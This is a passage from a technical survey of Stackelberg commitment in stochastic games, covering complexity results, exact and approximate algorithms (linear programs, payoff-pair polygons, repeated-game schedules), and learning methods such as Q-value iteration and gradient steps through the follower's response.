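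Suppose the leader picks the part "$x_1$ is true". One column gives the leader 1 and moves on to the state for $x_1$, and the other gives the follower 1 immediately. If the leader has committed to play "true" for $x_1$, the follower gets 1 from either column and chooses the one that helps the leader. If there is any chance that the leader will play "false", the follower takes its 1 immediately and the leader gets nothing. For the part "$x_2$ is false", the leader gets 1 only if it has committed to play "false" for $x_2$ with certainty.

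The leader thus earns 1 from a clause exactly when its commitments for the variables satisfy that clause. A leader without memory must play the same way in the state for $x_1$ whichever clause came before, so its commitments form a single assignment. It can earn 1 on average if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

If the leader could remember the clause, it could play "true" for $x_1$ after one clause and "false" after another, and the reduction would fail. For a leader with a memory of $h$ periods, Letchford and colleagues insert $h$ empty states before each variable, so that the leader has forgotten the clause by the time it acts. No number of empty states is enough when memory is unlimited, so they use the knapsack problem for that case.

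The 3SAT game also shows that good approximations are hard to compute. The leader's best payoff in this game is the largest share of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of this share, so the same limit applies to the leader's best payoff from a stationary commitment.

### Game trees

A game tree lists every course of play, and each position in it has only one history. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, collect the results for trees in which the leader may randomise.

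| Game tree | Leader cannot signal | Leader can signal |
|---|---|---|
| Players take turns, no chance moves | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Players take turns, with chance moves | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | Polynomial |
| Some simultaneous moves, no chance moves | NP-hard, approximation open | Polynomial |

The knapsack game illustrates why chance moves make the problem hard. The leader may want something from the follower on several branches, and each demand makes the follower less willing to enter. In a game without chance moves, the leader can steer play towards an outcome it likes and punish every departure as harshly as possible. Hidden moves also make the problem NP-hard, and simultaneous moves count as hidden because neither player sees the other's choice before making its own.

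A polynomial-time algorithm for game trees may be useless for a stochastic game, because its running time is polynomial in the size of the tree. A game with two actions per player and 20 periods has a short description, but its tree has about a trillion branches.

Games in which different paths can lead to the same position lie between the two. Bošanský and colleagues at first stated that the problem is NP-hard for these games even with signalling, but they withdrew the theorem after finding an error in the proof and listed the question as open.

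### Far-sighted followers and hidden states

The model in which the leader controls only information becomes hard if the follower looks ahead. Gan and colleagues give a small example in which the leader wants the follower to move on to a particular state. If the leader tells the follower everything, it earns 6 when the follower is myopic but only 4/3 when the follower is far-sighted, because a far-sighted follower circles between two earlier states to keep receiving information. The leader can do better by telling the far-sighted follower less, but it has to weigh what it says in each state against what the follower could get elsewhere.

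Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best stationary commitment against such a follower. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, show that in games of fixed length where the leader's messages may depend on the date as well as the state, it is NP-hard to guarantee even some fixed fraction of the best payoff. The problem remains NP-hard if the follower is willing to lose a little by obeying.

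Rules with memory can also earn the leader strictly more than memoryless ones. If the follower gave up a good opportunity to reach a state, the leader has to treat it well there to make that choice worthwhile. If the follower gave up nothing, the leader can act in its own interest. A memoryless rule has to treat the follower the same way in both cases.

Allowing memory makes the computation easier. Bernasconi and colleagues can approximate the best history-dependent commitment in polynomial time, using promises in place of histories. A rule without memory must treat all paths to the same state the same way, as at the variable states in the 3SAT game, whereas a rule with memory can treat each path separately.

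*Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) shows that, in the game trees it studies, finding the best commitment is NP-hard when the follower looks at least two moves ahead, regardless of how the follower breaks ties.

In all of these models, both players see the state. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, show that the problem is PSPACE-hard if the state can stay hidden. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and researchers believe it is larger.

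The problem remains hard even if the leader sees everything and only the follower lacks information. Suppose the follower first chooses between two activities. In activity $a$, it controls a system whose state it cannot see, and the leader always earns nothing. The leader prefers that the follower choose the other activity, so it does best to tell the follower nothing in $a$. Computing how much the follower can earn in $a$ without the leader's information is PSPACE-hard.

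In activity $b$, the follower guesses the outcome of a coin toss and gets 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The leader sees the coin and reveals it with probability $x$, so the follower's expected payoff is $x$, and the leader gets $1-x$. If the follower can earn 0.37 from $a$, the leader should set $x = 0.37$ and get 0.63. At $x = 0.36$ the follower would choose $a$. To set $x$ correctly, the leader has to know what $a$ is worth to the follower, and computing that value is the PSPACE-hard problem.

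The difficulty disappears if, at the end of each period, both players learn the state and everything else that happened. For games with a fixed number of periods, Gan and colleagues can then compute, in polynomial time, a commitment with memory and signals that is as close to optimal as desired. This also covers the open entry in the 2012 table for games of finite length, though only with a nearly optimal commitment.

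### What NP-hardness rules out

NP-hardness is a worst-case result. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best commitment in every game in the class, but an algorithm may still be fast on most of the games people want to solve.

The knapsack result is also limited, because the knapsack problem is hard only when the weights and values are large numbers. Otherwise, a standard method can tabulate the best value for every possible total weight, which takes about 100,000 steps for 100 items and a weight limit of 1,000. Even when the numbers are large, rounding them loses little, which fits the finding that trees with chance moves are easy to approximate. The 3SAT game contains no large numbers, so neither rounding nor tabulating helps there.

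The Exponential Time Hypothesis would give a lower bound on running time, which NP-hardness alone does not. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. The 3SAT game has one state for each variable and each clause, plus two more, so finding the best stationary commitment would take time exponential in the number of states.

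The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3SAT with a computer-checked proof. Its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

which grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. The reductions from 3SAT therefore still show that these games are NP-hard, but they no longer support an exponential lower bound.

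The refutation does not give a faster algorithm for the games either. The reductions turn formulas into games, but using the new algorithm would require an efficient translation from games to formulas. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that such translations often create too many variables. One of his examples is Subset Sum, the knapsack problem with every item's value equal to its weight. The best algorithms for it still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$ items. He adds that a lower bound derived from the hypothesis may still be true, although the hypothesis no longer supports it.

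The new algorithm has no practical effect on solving 3SAT itself. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the search method that practical solvers use.

Whether P equals NP remains open. If they are equal, the knapsack and 3SAT games have polynomial-time algorithms, though not necessarily practical ones. Games with hidden states could still be hard, because PSPACE may be larger than P even if P equals NP.

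## Algorithms for finite games

The basic method for computing an optimal commitment applies to a one-shot game given as a payoff table. Most algorithms for games with several periods build on this method and differ mainly in whether the leader can remember the past and whether it can send signals.

### One linear program for each follower action

The leader's payoff jumps wherever the follower changes its response, but between the jumps it is linear in the leader's mixture. Conitzer and Sandholm used this in 2006. They fixed a follower action $j$ and searched only among the mixtures $x$ to which $j$ is a best response:

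$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i x_i\,u_L(i,j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\,u_F(i,j) \ \ge\ \sum_i x_i\,u_F(i,k)\ \text{ for every } k,$$

where the $x_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Solving this linear program for each $j$ and keeping the best answer gives the optimal commitment. In the first game of this reference, where the leader plays U with probability $p$, there are two programs.

| Follower's action | Mixtures that make it a best response | Leader's payoff | Best $p$ | Leader gets |
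|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | $p \ge 1/2$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| R | $p \le 1/2$ | $2+p$ | 1/2 | 2.5 |

A game with several periods also has a payoff table, with one row for each complete plan of the leader, but the table is usually far too large. If each player has two actions and the game lasts three periods, the leader has to plan for one situation at the start, four after the first period and sixteen after the second. With two possible actions in each of these 21 situations, the table has about two million rows.

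### Mixed-integer programs for stationary policies

Vorobeychik and Singh avoid the large table by restricting the leader to stationary policies, although the best of these can be far from optimal. The inputs are a discounted stochastic game and the probabilities of the starting states. The unknowns are the leader's probabilities $\pi(u \mid s)$, the two players' values $V_L(s)$ and $V_F(s)$, and a variable $\phi(v \mid s)$ that is 1 if the follower plays $v$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. Let $Q_F(s,v)$ be the follower's payoff from playing $v$ now and continuing optimally:

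$$Q_F(s,v) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid s)\Big[g_F(s,u,v) + \beta_F\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,u,v)\,V_F(s')\Big].$$

For a large constant $Z$, the program requires

$$0 \ \le\ V_F(s) - Q_F(s,v) \ \le\ Z\,\big(1-\phi(v \mid s)\big).$$

The left inequality makes $V_F$ at least as large as the payoff from any action. When $\phi$ is 1, the right inequality forces $V_F$ to equal the payoff from the chosen action, which must therefore be a best response. When $\phi$ is 0, the right inequality has no effect because its right side is so large. A similar constraint computes the leader's value.

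The products of $\pi$ and $V_F$ make this program nonconvex. To remove them, Vorobeychik and Singh restrict the probabilities to a short list of values, such as multiples of one quarter, and use binary variables to pick among them. The product of a binary variable and a bounded variable can be written as a few linear inequalities, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program. They compared the two versions on 100 random games with two actions per player.

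| | States | Leader's average payoff | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact nonlinear program | 5 | 9.83 | 375 seconds |
| Linear program with 5 probability levels | 5 | 10.16 | 5 seconds |
| Exact nonlinear program | 6 | 9.64 | 1,964 seconds |
| Linear program with 5 probability levels | 6 | 11.26 | 25 seconds |

The approximation gave better policies because the nonlinear solver, even with ten random restarts, missed the best solutions and found no feasible one in 20 percent of the games. Adding a sixth state made both methods about five times slower.

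Vorobeychik and Singh also bound the leader's loss from rounding, but the bound does not hold in general. Suppose the leader mixes two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The follower gets $3(1-p)$ from action A, $6p$ from action B and 2 from action M, and the leader gets 1 if the follower plays M and 0 otherwise. M is a best response only at $p = 1/3$, where the leader earns 1. If the leader can use only multiples of one tenth, it earns 0, although the bound limits the loss to 0.1. The proof assumes that the follower's action remains a best response after the leader's mixture is rounded. If M paid slightly more than 2, a fine enough grid would contain a mixture to which M is a best response. Finer grids therefore approach the optimum in almost every game, but the grid size alone does not bound the remaining loss.

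The application is a patrol problem in which a single boat protects five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor and can move only between connected points on a map. The state is the boat's position, which the attacker sees. In each period the attacker either waits or attacks a target, and an attack ends the game. If the boat moves to the attacked target, both players get 0. Otherwise the attacker gains the target's value and the defender loses it. Two targets share the highest value, and the boat cannot go directly from one to the other.

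Vorobeychik and Singh then made the attacker risk-averse by replacing a gain of $h$ with $1-e^{-\alpha h}$. They computed policies for a risk-neutral attacker and for $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 5$, each with discount factors of 0.1, 0.75 and 0.999. The more risk-averse the attacker, the more targets the boat visited. A risk-neutral attacker is indifferent between a target worth 1 that the boat covers half the time and an uncovered target worth 0.5. At $\alpha = 5$, the first is worth 0.50 to the attacker and the second 0.92, so the boat has to cover less valuable targets too.

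This effect faded as the players became more patient. A patient attacker can wait until the boat heads for one of the two most valuable targets and then attack safely, so it takes little risk anyway.

### What signals add

Signals do not help the leader in a one-shot game with one follower. After each signal the follower faces some mixture of the leader's actions, and the leader could instead commit to whichever of these mixtures gives it the highest payoff.

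Letchford and colleagues use a three-state game to show that this changes when the follower has an earlier decision to make. In the first state the follower can leave, which gives it 1 and the leader 0, or continue to the second state with no immediate loss. There the players choose simultaneously, with the payoffs below (leader's first), and then the game moves to a final state with no payoffs.

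| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without signals, the follower plays L only if the leader plays U with probability at least 0.95. But then the follower expects at most 0.1 from continuing, so it leaves. If U is less likely, the follower plays R. The leader gets 0 either way.

Now suppose the leader draws its action in advance, choosing U with probability 0.526, and tells the follower the result when they reach the second state. The follower plays L after U and R after D. Continuing gives the follower 1 on average, so it is willing to continue, and the leader earns 1.05. A bad signal doesn't change this decision because the follower hears it only after continuing.

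The timing of the signal can matter. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues give an example in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*. The follower can leave at once and get 2, or go on. If it goes on, it can stop, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, or continue to a state where only the leader acts. There the leader gets 0 and can give the follower either 3 or 0.

The leader draws its final action with equal odds and reveals the result between the follower's first and second choices. The follower stops if the result is bad and continues if it is good, so the follower expects 2 and the leader expects 1. If the leader revealed the result before the first choice, the follower would leave whenever it was bad. If the leader revealed it only at the end, the follower would expect 1.5 from continuing and would leave at the start. The leader would get 0 in both cases.

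### Game trees

Signals also simplify the computation. In a small tree modelled on an example by Bošanský and colleagues, the follower can leave, which gives payoffs $(0,2)$ with the leader's listed first, or stay and choose A or B. The leader then chooses between $(2,1)$ and $(0,0)$ after A, or between $(1,3)$ and $(0,1)$ after B.

Their algorithm works backwards and computes, for each position, every pair of payoffs that the leader can bring about.

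1. After A, these are the pairs on the line from $(2,1)$ to $(0,0)$, since the leader can randomise. After B, they are the pairs on the line from $(1,3)$ to $(0,1)$.
2. If the follower picks B when the leader wants A, the leader can hold it to 1. The follower therefore accepts A only if A gives it at least 1, which leaves the single pair $(2,1)$. Similarly, it accepts B if B gives it at least 0, so the whole line remains.
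3. A leader that can signal may recommend A sometimes and B at other times, so it can reach every average of these pairs. They form a triangle with corners $(2,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(0,1)$.
4. At the start, the follower stays only for at least 2. The best remaining pair for the leader is $(1.5,2)$.

A second, forward pass turns this pair into a strategy. Since $(1.5,2)$ lies halfway between $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$, the leader recommends A or B with equal probability and punishes the follower if it disobeys. Without signals, the leader cannot average across the follower's choices and can get at most 1.

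When chance moves, the algorithm averages the sets for the possible next positions, weighted by their probabilities. The computation takes time proportional to the number of decision points times the number of possible endings. In the knapsack game, a leader that can send signals can demand part of an item. It always demands items B and C and demands A a fifth of the time, for an expected payoff of 10.2, compared with 10 without signals. The problem becomes easy because choosing the items with the most value per unit of weight is now optimal.

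For trees with simultaneous moves, Bošanský and colleagues use a single linear program whose main unknowns are the probabilities $\delta(h)$ that play reaches each position $h$. Describing strategies by these probabilities, instead of giving a probability to every complete plan, keeps the program about as small as the tree. This is the idea behind the sequence form.

Write $huv$ for the position that follows $h$ when the leader plays $u$ and the follower plays $v$. Let $w(h)$ be the follower's expected payoff from $h$, multiplied by $\delta(h)$, and let $\mu(h)$ be the lowest payoff to which the leader can hold the follower from $h$ onward. For every recommended action $v$ and alternative $v'$, the program requires

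$$\sum_u w(huv)\ \ge\ \sum_u \delta(huv)\,\mu(huv').$$

The left side is the follower's expected payoff if it obeys. The right side is its expected payoff if it plays $v'$ instead and the leader then punishes it for the rest of the game. One can compute $\mu$ beforehand because it comes from a zero-sum game.

A rounding method by Bošanský and colleagues covers the NP-hard case of a turn-taking tree with chance moves and no signals. For each position and each rounded level of the leader's payoff, it stores the most the leader can offer the follower at that level. The method never rounds the follower's payoff, because a tiny error in it could change the follower's choice. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the running time by eight.

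### Graphs and memory

When different paths lead to the same position, the game is a graph rather than a tree, and a rule that depends on the path might have to cover exponentially many histories. Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček (2021), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games*, give the leader a small memory instead of the full history. They consider turn-based games without chance moves.

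In one example, the follower can leave with 5 or continue. If it continues, the leader moves up or down, but both moves lead to the same position, where the follower acts. The leader wants the outcome $(3,4)$ after moving up and $(1,6)$ after moving down, with its own payoff listed first. If it moves each way half the time, the follower expects 5 and continues, and the leader expects 2. The leader's move signals which response it wants. A leader that forgot its move could not punish the wrong response and would earn only 1.

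The algorithm makes a backward and a forward pass, as in the tree method. Each memory state lists the moves the follower should make next. If the follower deviates, the memory switches permanently to a "red flag" state, in which the leader punishes the follower. The number of memory states grows only linearly with the number of positions. For graphs with cycles, Aradhye and colleagues show that some optimal solution visits each position at most twice, so a modified version of the algorithm still works.

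As printed, the backward pass assumes that the leader can achieve any average of the outcomes it can reach from a position. This is true if the leader has a suitable move to use as a signal. But in the small tree above, the follower makes the first two choices, so the pass would compute a value of 1.5 for the leader, who can get only 1 without signals. The problem goes away if the leader can also announce the result of a coin toss.

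### Polygons of payoff pairs

The same approach extends to general stochastic games in which the leader has memory and can signal. The algorithm computes the set $\mathcal V_t(s)$ of payoff pairs that the leader can deliver from state $s$ and period $t$ onward, instead of one value per state.

1. After the last period, set every $\mathcal V_t(s)$ to the single pair $(0,0)$.
2. Going back one period at a time, find the pairs that the leader can deliver in each state by choosing probabilities for the joint actions and a next pair from $\mathcal V_{t+1}(s')$ for each outcome. The follower must be willing to obey each recommendation.
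3. At the start, pick the pair with the highest payoff for the leader.
4. During play, keep the current pair as a target. In each period, solve step 2 for that target and carry forward the next pair that matches what happened.

The target plays the same role as a promised value. Signals make each set convex, so with two players it is a polygon. Step 2 multiplies probabilities by next pairs, but the conditions become linear if each product is treated as a single unknown.

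In the three-state game, the polygon for the second state has corners at $(2, 0.1)$, $(0,2)$, $(0, 0.095)$ and $(1.905, 0.095)$. The follower can get 1 by leaving, which removes the part of the polygon where it gets less than 1. The leader's best remaining point is on the edge from $(2,0.1)$ to $(0,2)$ and gives the leader 1.05.

The polygons can gain corners in every period, so practical methods approximate them. QPACE, an algorithm by MacDermed and others for discounted games without commitment, describes each polygon by a fixed list of edge directions. It starts with polygons that are too large and repeatedly solves one linear program per edge to find how far that edge can move inward. Letchford and colleagues adapted it to commitment by deleting the constraints that make the leader willing to follow its own strategy.

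The adapted algorithm reaches any chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$ in polynomial time. The polygons it returns contain every exact solution, but they may also contain solutions in which the follower could gain up to $\varepsilon$ by disobeying. If the follower did so, the leader could lose much more than $\varepsilon$.

Letchford and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games, usually with five states, four joint actions and a discount factor of 0.9, and averaged the results over 1,000 games. The running time grew in proportion to the number of states and joint actions. A player that could not commit but could choose its favourite equilibrium did much better than one that had to accept a bargaining compromise, and the ability to commit added comparatively little.

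Commitment added even less value as the players became more patient, because patient players can deter each other with threats they would be willing to carry out. The follower's payoff fell as patience grew, since the leader had more ways to steer play in its own favour. These results are for games with random payoffs, which may include few situations like the tax game, where the leader gets nothing without commitment.

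Gan and colleagues approximate each set of available payoff pairs with a polygon that lies inside it, so the follower never gains by disobeying. In their games, both players learn the full history at the end of each period, so the payoff pairs available next depend only on the last state and actions. With 10 states and two actions per player, 40 polygons per period are enough, however many histories there are.

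The algorithm builds each polygon from a finite set of points. For each point, it solves a linear program to check whether the leader can deliver it, then joins the points that pass. Gan and colleagues place the points specially because a plain grid would not keep the follower's incentives exact. The leader's payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and the running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game. Writing out the whole strategy would take exponential space, so the leader computes its next action during play, as in step 4.

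### An exact method when players take turns

*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) gives an exact algorithm for turn-taking games of finite length with chance moves, visible states and a leader that can signal. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game graph, not the game tree.

Turn-taking helps because the follower knows the state and the leader's past moves when it acts. The most the follower can get by disobeying therefore depends only on the state, so the algorithm computes it in advance. The algorithm then solves a planning problem in which the follower's future payoff must never fall below that amount.

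The upper edge of the set of payoff pairs may have exponentially many corners. The algorithm looks only for the point on this edge where the follower gets exactly the payoff it requires. It maximises a weighted sum of the two payoffs, with weight $\theta$ on the leader's, and adjusts $\theta$ by bisection. For a given $\theta$, the maximisation is close to an ordinary dynamic programme.

In the small tree above, the follower needs a payoff of at least 2 to stay. At $\theta = 3/4$ the best pair is $(2,1)$, which gives the follower too little, and at $\theta = 1/2$ it is $(1,3)$, which gives more than needed. Further bisection converges to $\theta = 2/3$ and finds no corner between these two pairs, so the answer is their average, $(1.5,2)$.

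Zhang and colleagues prove that neighbouring corners cannot be too close together, so a polynomial number of halvings is always enough to find the right two. Storing every intermediate result also keeps the total number of calculations polynomial.

### Repeating the same game

Players often repeat the same one-shot game, moving simultaneously in every round. The leader remembers past rounds but cannot signal before each new one. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies this case for $T$ rounds without discounting, with the Prisoner's Dilemma as one example.

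| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Leader defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round the follower always defects, so the leader gets at most 1. Over many rounds, the leader can threaten to defect for the rest of the game, which holds the follower to 1 per round. A linear program finds the mix of action pairs that gives the leader the most while giving the follower at least this threat value. Here the mix is two thirds $(5,0)$ and one third $(3,3)$, which gives the leader 4.33 per round, the most any commitment can earn.

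The leader then turns the mix into a schedule, putting the follower's worst rounds first. With 301 rounds, it is as follows.

| Rounds | Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff per round | Follower's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 201 to 300 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 301 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

The follower gets 305 in total if it keeps to the schedule and 301 if it defects in the first round. If the good rounds came first, the follower would collect them and then defect. The last round is a reward that stops it from defecting near the end. The leader averages 4.32.

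In general, the first method of Collina and colleagues loses an amount proportional to $1/T$. The constant can be enormous in a game with many actions, because the schedule needs whole numbers of rounds and the fractions in the mix can have enormous denominators. Their second method draws the rounds at random from the mix, sorts them and adjusts a few. Its error does not depend on the number of actions but shrinks only as $1/T^{0.25}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

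They leave open whether one method can combine the two advantages, but a small change to the first method does. The linear program has only two constraints besides non-negativity, so some optimal mix uses at most two action pairs. The leader can play the follower's worse pair first, round the number of better rounds up, and add the final reward. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the rounding and the reward each reduce the leader's total payoff by at most 2, so it loses at most $4/T$ per round regardless of the number of actions. The follower still complies because departing gives it at most its highest payoff once and the threat value afterwards, while continuing with the schedule gives it at least the threat value on average and then its highest payoff in the last round.

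Collina and colleagues prove that when three players commit in order, it is NP-hard even to approximate the first player's best payoff to within an error that shrinks like $1/T^{1/k}$, for any fixed $k$.

### Choosing a method

The table matches each kind of game with a method. None of these methods covers a general stochastic game in which the leader has memory but no signals, unless the game is short enough to write out as a tree.

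| Game | What the leader can use | Method | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot table | A mixture | One linear program per follower action | Exact | Polynomial |
| Discounted stochastic game | A stationary policy | Mixed-integer program of Vorobeychik and Singh | Best policy on a grid of probabilities | Can grow exponentially |
| Turn-taking tree with chance moves | No signals | Rounding method of Bošanský and colleagues | Within $\varepsilon$ | Polynomial in the tree and $1/\varepsilon$ |
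| Tree with simultaneous moves | Signals | Single linear program of Bošanský and colleagues | Exact | Polynomial in the tree |
| Turn-taking graph without chance moves | Memory and a public coin toss | Memory states of Aradhye and colleagues | Exact | Polynomial in the graph |
| Turn-taking stochastic game of finite length | Memory and signals | Weighted search of Zhang and colleagues | Exact | Polynomial |
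| Stochastic game of finite length, history revealed each period | Memory and signals | Inner polygons of Gan and colleagues | Within $\varepsilon$, follower always willing to obey | Polynomial in the game and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Discounted stochastic game with visible states | Memory and signals | QPACE as adapted by Letchford and colleagues | Within $\varepsilon$, follower may gain up to $\varepsilon$ by disobeying | Polynomial |
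| One-shot game repeated $T$ times | Memory | Ordered schedule of Collina and colleagues | Error shrinks as $1/T$ | Polynomial |

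## Learning to lead, and followers who learn

The algorithms of the previous section require a complete description of the game, which a leader often lacks. It may not know how actions change the state or what the follower wants. The follower may also be learning from experience which actions yield high rewards instead of computing a best response.

### Value iteration and its cycles

Many learning methods build on Q-value iteration. For each player $i$, leader or follower, it keeps a table of estimates $Q_i(s,u,v)$, the payoff that the player expects from the actions $u$ and $v$ in state $s$ and from all later play. In each round the algorithm reads off the actions that the current tables favour,

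$$v^*(s,u) = \arg\max_v Q_F(s,u,v), \qquad u^*(s) = \arg\max_u Q_L\big(s,u,v^*(s,u)\big),$$

and recomputes both tables on the assumption that play continues with those actions:

$$Q_i(s,u,v) \leftarrow g_i(s,u,v) + \beta\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,u,v)\,Q_i\big(s',u^*(s'),v^*(s',u^*(s'))\big).$$

This version needs the transition probabilities $P$. Q-learning replaces the sum with transitions that the players observe, so they do not need to know $P$.

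The leader chooses its action separately in each state and takes later play as given. The method therefore searches for the feedback Stackelberg solution, and in the tax game it would find a rate of 1 and no investment. It is also limited to single actions, so in the first game of this reference the leader would play D and earn 2, although a mixture earns 2.5.

The tables may also never converge, for example in a game with two states and a discount factor of 0.75, in which only one player acts in each state.

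| State | Who acts | Action | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leader | Hold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Leader | Pass | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Follower | Hold | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Follower | Pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If both players always hold, state 1 is worth 4 to the leader, and passing would be worth 9, so the leader passes. The follower then gets 4 in state 2 by always holding and 5.1 by always passing, so it passes too. But if both pass, the leader earns nothing and prefers to hold. If the leader holds, the follower earns nothing by passing, so it also holds, and the cycle repeats.

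Starting from tables of zeros, the iteration eventually repeats every five rounds, with the leader's estimate for state 1 cycling through 6.8, 6.1, 5.6, 5.2 and 6.1. The game has a solution in which both players randomise (the leader passes with probability 2/3 and the follower with probability 5/12), but the algorithm cannot represent it.

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, bound the error after a finite number of rounds. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that either player's estimated payoff could fall if the other player alone changed its action. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, then after $k$ rounds the estimates are within

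$$\frac{6\beta^k}{1-\beta} + \frac{3\varepsilon}{1-\beta}$$

of a fixed point. The first term vanishes as $k$ grows, but the second does not. Since no estimate can be wrong by more than $2/(1-\beta)$ anyway, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 2/3. It also presupposes a fixed point, which the game above lacks.

Their test game has one state, two actions per player and a discount factor of 0.8. At its solution $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the second term is 7.5, although the true error shrinks to zero. With only one state, every table after the first round equals the payoffs plus a constant, so the algorithm already picks the right actions. It cannot cycle on such a game, which makes the game a weak test.

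In zero-sum games the iteration always converges. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that each round multiplies the error by at most the discount factor. For other games, *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2024) proposes changing the leader's policy only in ways that raise the leader's payoff against a best-responding follower, which rules out cycles.

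### The gradient through the follower's response

If actions are continuous, the leader can improve its plan by small steps. To choose the direction of each step, it has to know how the follower's response $v^*$ will change. The follower's first-order condition, $\partial J_F/\partial v = 0$, holds before and after a small change in $u$. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{dv^*}{du} = -\Big(\frac{\partial^2 J_F}{\partial v^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 J_F}{\partial v\,\partial u}, \qquad \frac{dJ_L}{du} = \frac{\partial J_L}{\partial u} + \Big(\frac{dv^*}{du}\Big)'\,\frac{\partial J_L}{\partial v}.$$

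In the one-shot duopoly with price $10 - 2(q_L+q_F)$, the second derivative of the follower's profit in its own output is −4 and the cross derivative is −2, so the follower cuts its output by half a unit for each unit the leader adds. With the follower's output held fixed, the derivative of the leader's profit is $10 - 4q_L - 2q_F$. The follower's response adds $(-\tfrac12)(-2q_L) = q_L$. Substituting $q_F = 2.5 - q_L/2$ gives a total of $5 - 2q_L$, which is zero at the Stackelberg output of 2.5. A leader that ignored the response term would produce 1.67, the output in the simultaneous game, and earn 5.56 instead of 6.25.

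The formula fails where the follower's response jumps. In the first game of this reference, the follower's payoff is linear in its own mixture, so its second derivative is zero and the inverse does not exist. The leader's payoff is $2+p$ below $p = 1/2$ and $p$ above it, so the leader could still follow its slope. From $p = 0.25$, steps of 0.1 take it to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, where the follower switches to L and the leader's payoff drops from 2.45 to 0.55. The slope is still positive, so the leader continues to $p = 1$, where it gets 1 instead of 2.5. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the same game with slightly different payoffs and notes that the optimum lies exactly on the jump.

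A common remedy is to smooth the follower's response. Suppose the follower plays R with probability $1/(1+e^{(2p-1)/0.05})$, which falls quickly but continuously around $p = 1/2$. The leader's payoff then has a smooth peak of 2.37 at $p = 0.39$. Smoothing removes the jump but leaves the second peak, so a leader that starts above 0.61 still climbs to $p = 1$. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2025) studies a leader facing a very large population of followers and adds a regularising term to the followers' rewards, which has a similar smoothing effect.

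Early deep-learning versions avoided the computationally demanding inverse. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues let each learner anticipate a single gradient step by its opponent. Garrido-Merchán shows the effect on a game in which the leader controls $x$ and gets $xy$, while the follower controls $y$ and gets $-xy$. Both variables start at 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. If each player follows its own gradient, $(x, y)$ spirals away from the solution at the origin, and its distance from the origin grows from 0.71 to 0.91 in fifty steps. If the leader anticipates one step by the follower, the distance falls to 0.50. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff computed the full implicit term in 2020.

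*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) applies the idea to software agents built on language models. The leader is a controller that sets a quality target and a subsidy for computing costs. The follower is the program that carries out the task, and it decides how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed to make its prompts and how much to use its tools. Wang trains a model of the follower on example behaviour, trains the leader against that model, and then uses live calls to restrict the follower's choices to a range that worked in practice.

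In an experiment with 300 live turns, the controller used 17.4 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) than a cautious baseline ($p = 0.022$). Quality did not differ significantly ($p = 0.44$), but a sample of this size does not rule out a modest loss. Wang does not claim to have found an equilibrium, since the trained model of the environment correlated poorly with the real environment.

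### Learning an unknown environment

A leader with memory and signals can combine learning with the value-set method of the previous section. Gan and colleagues study a game played over $T$ episodes of $H$ periods each. The payoffs are known but the transition probabilities are not. The leader's regret is what it would have earned by using the best commitment in every episode, minus what it earned.

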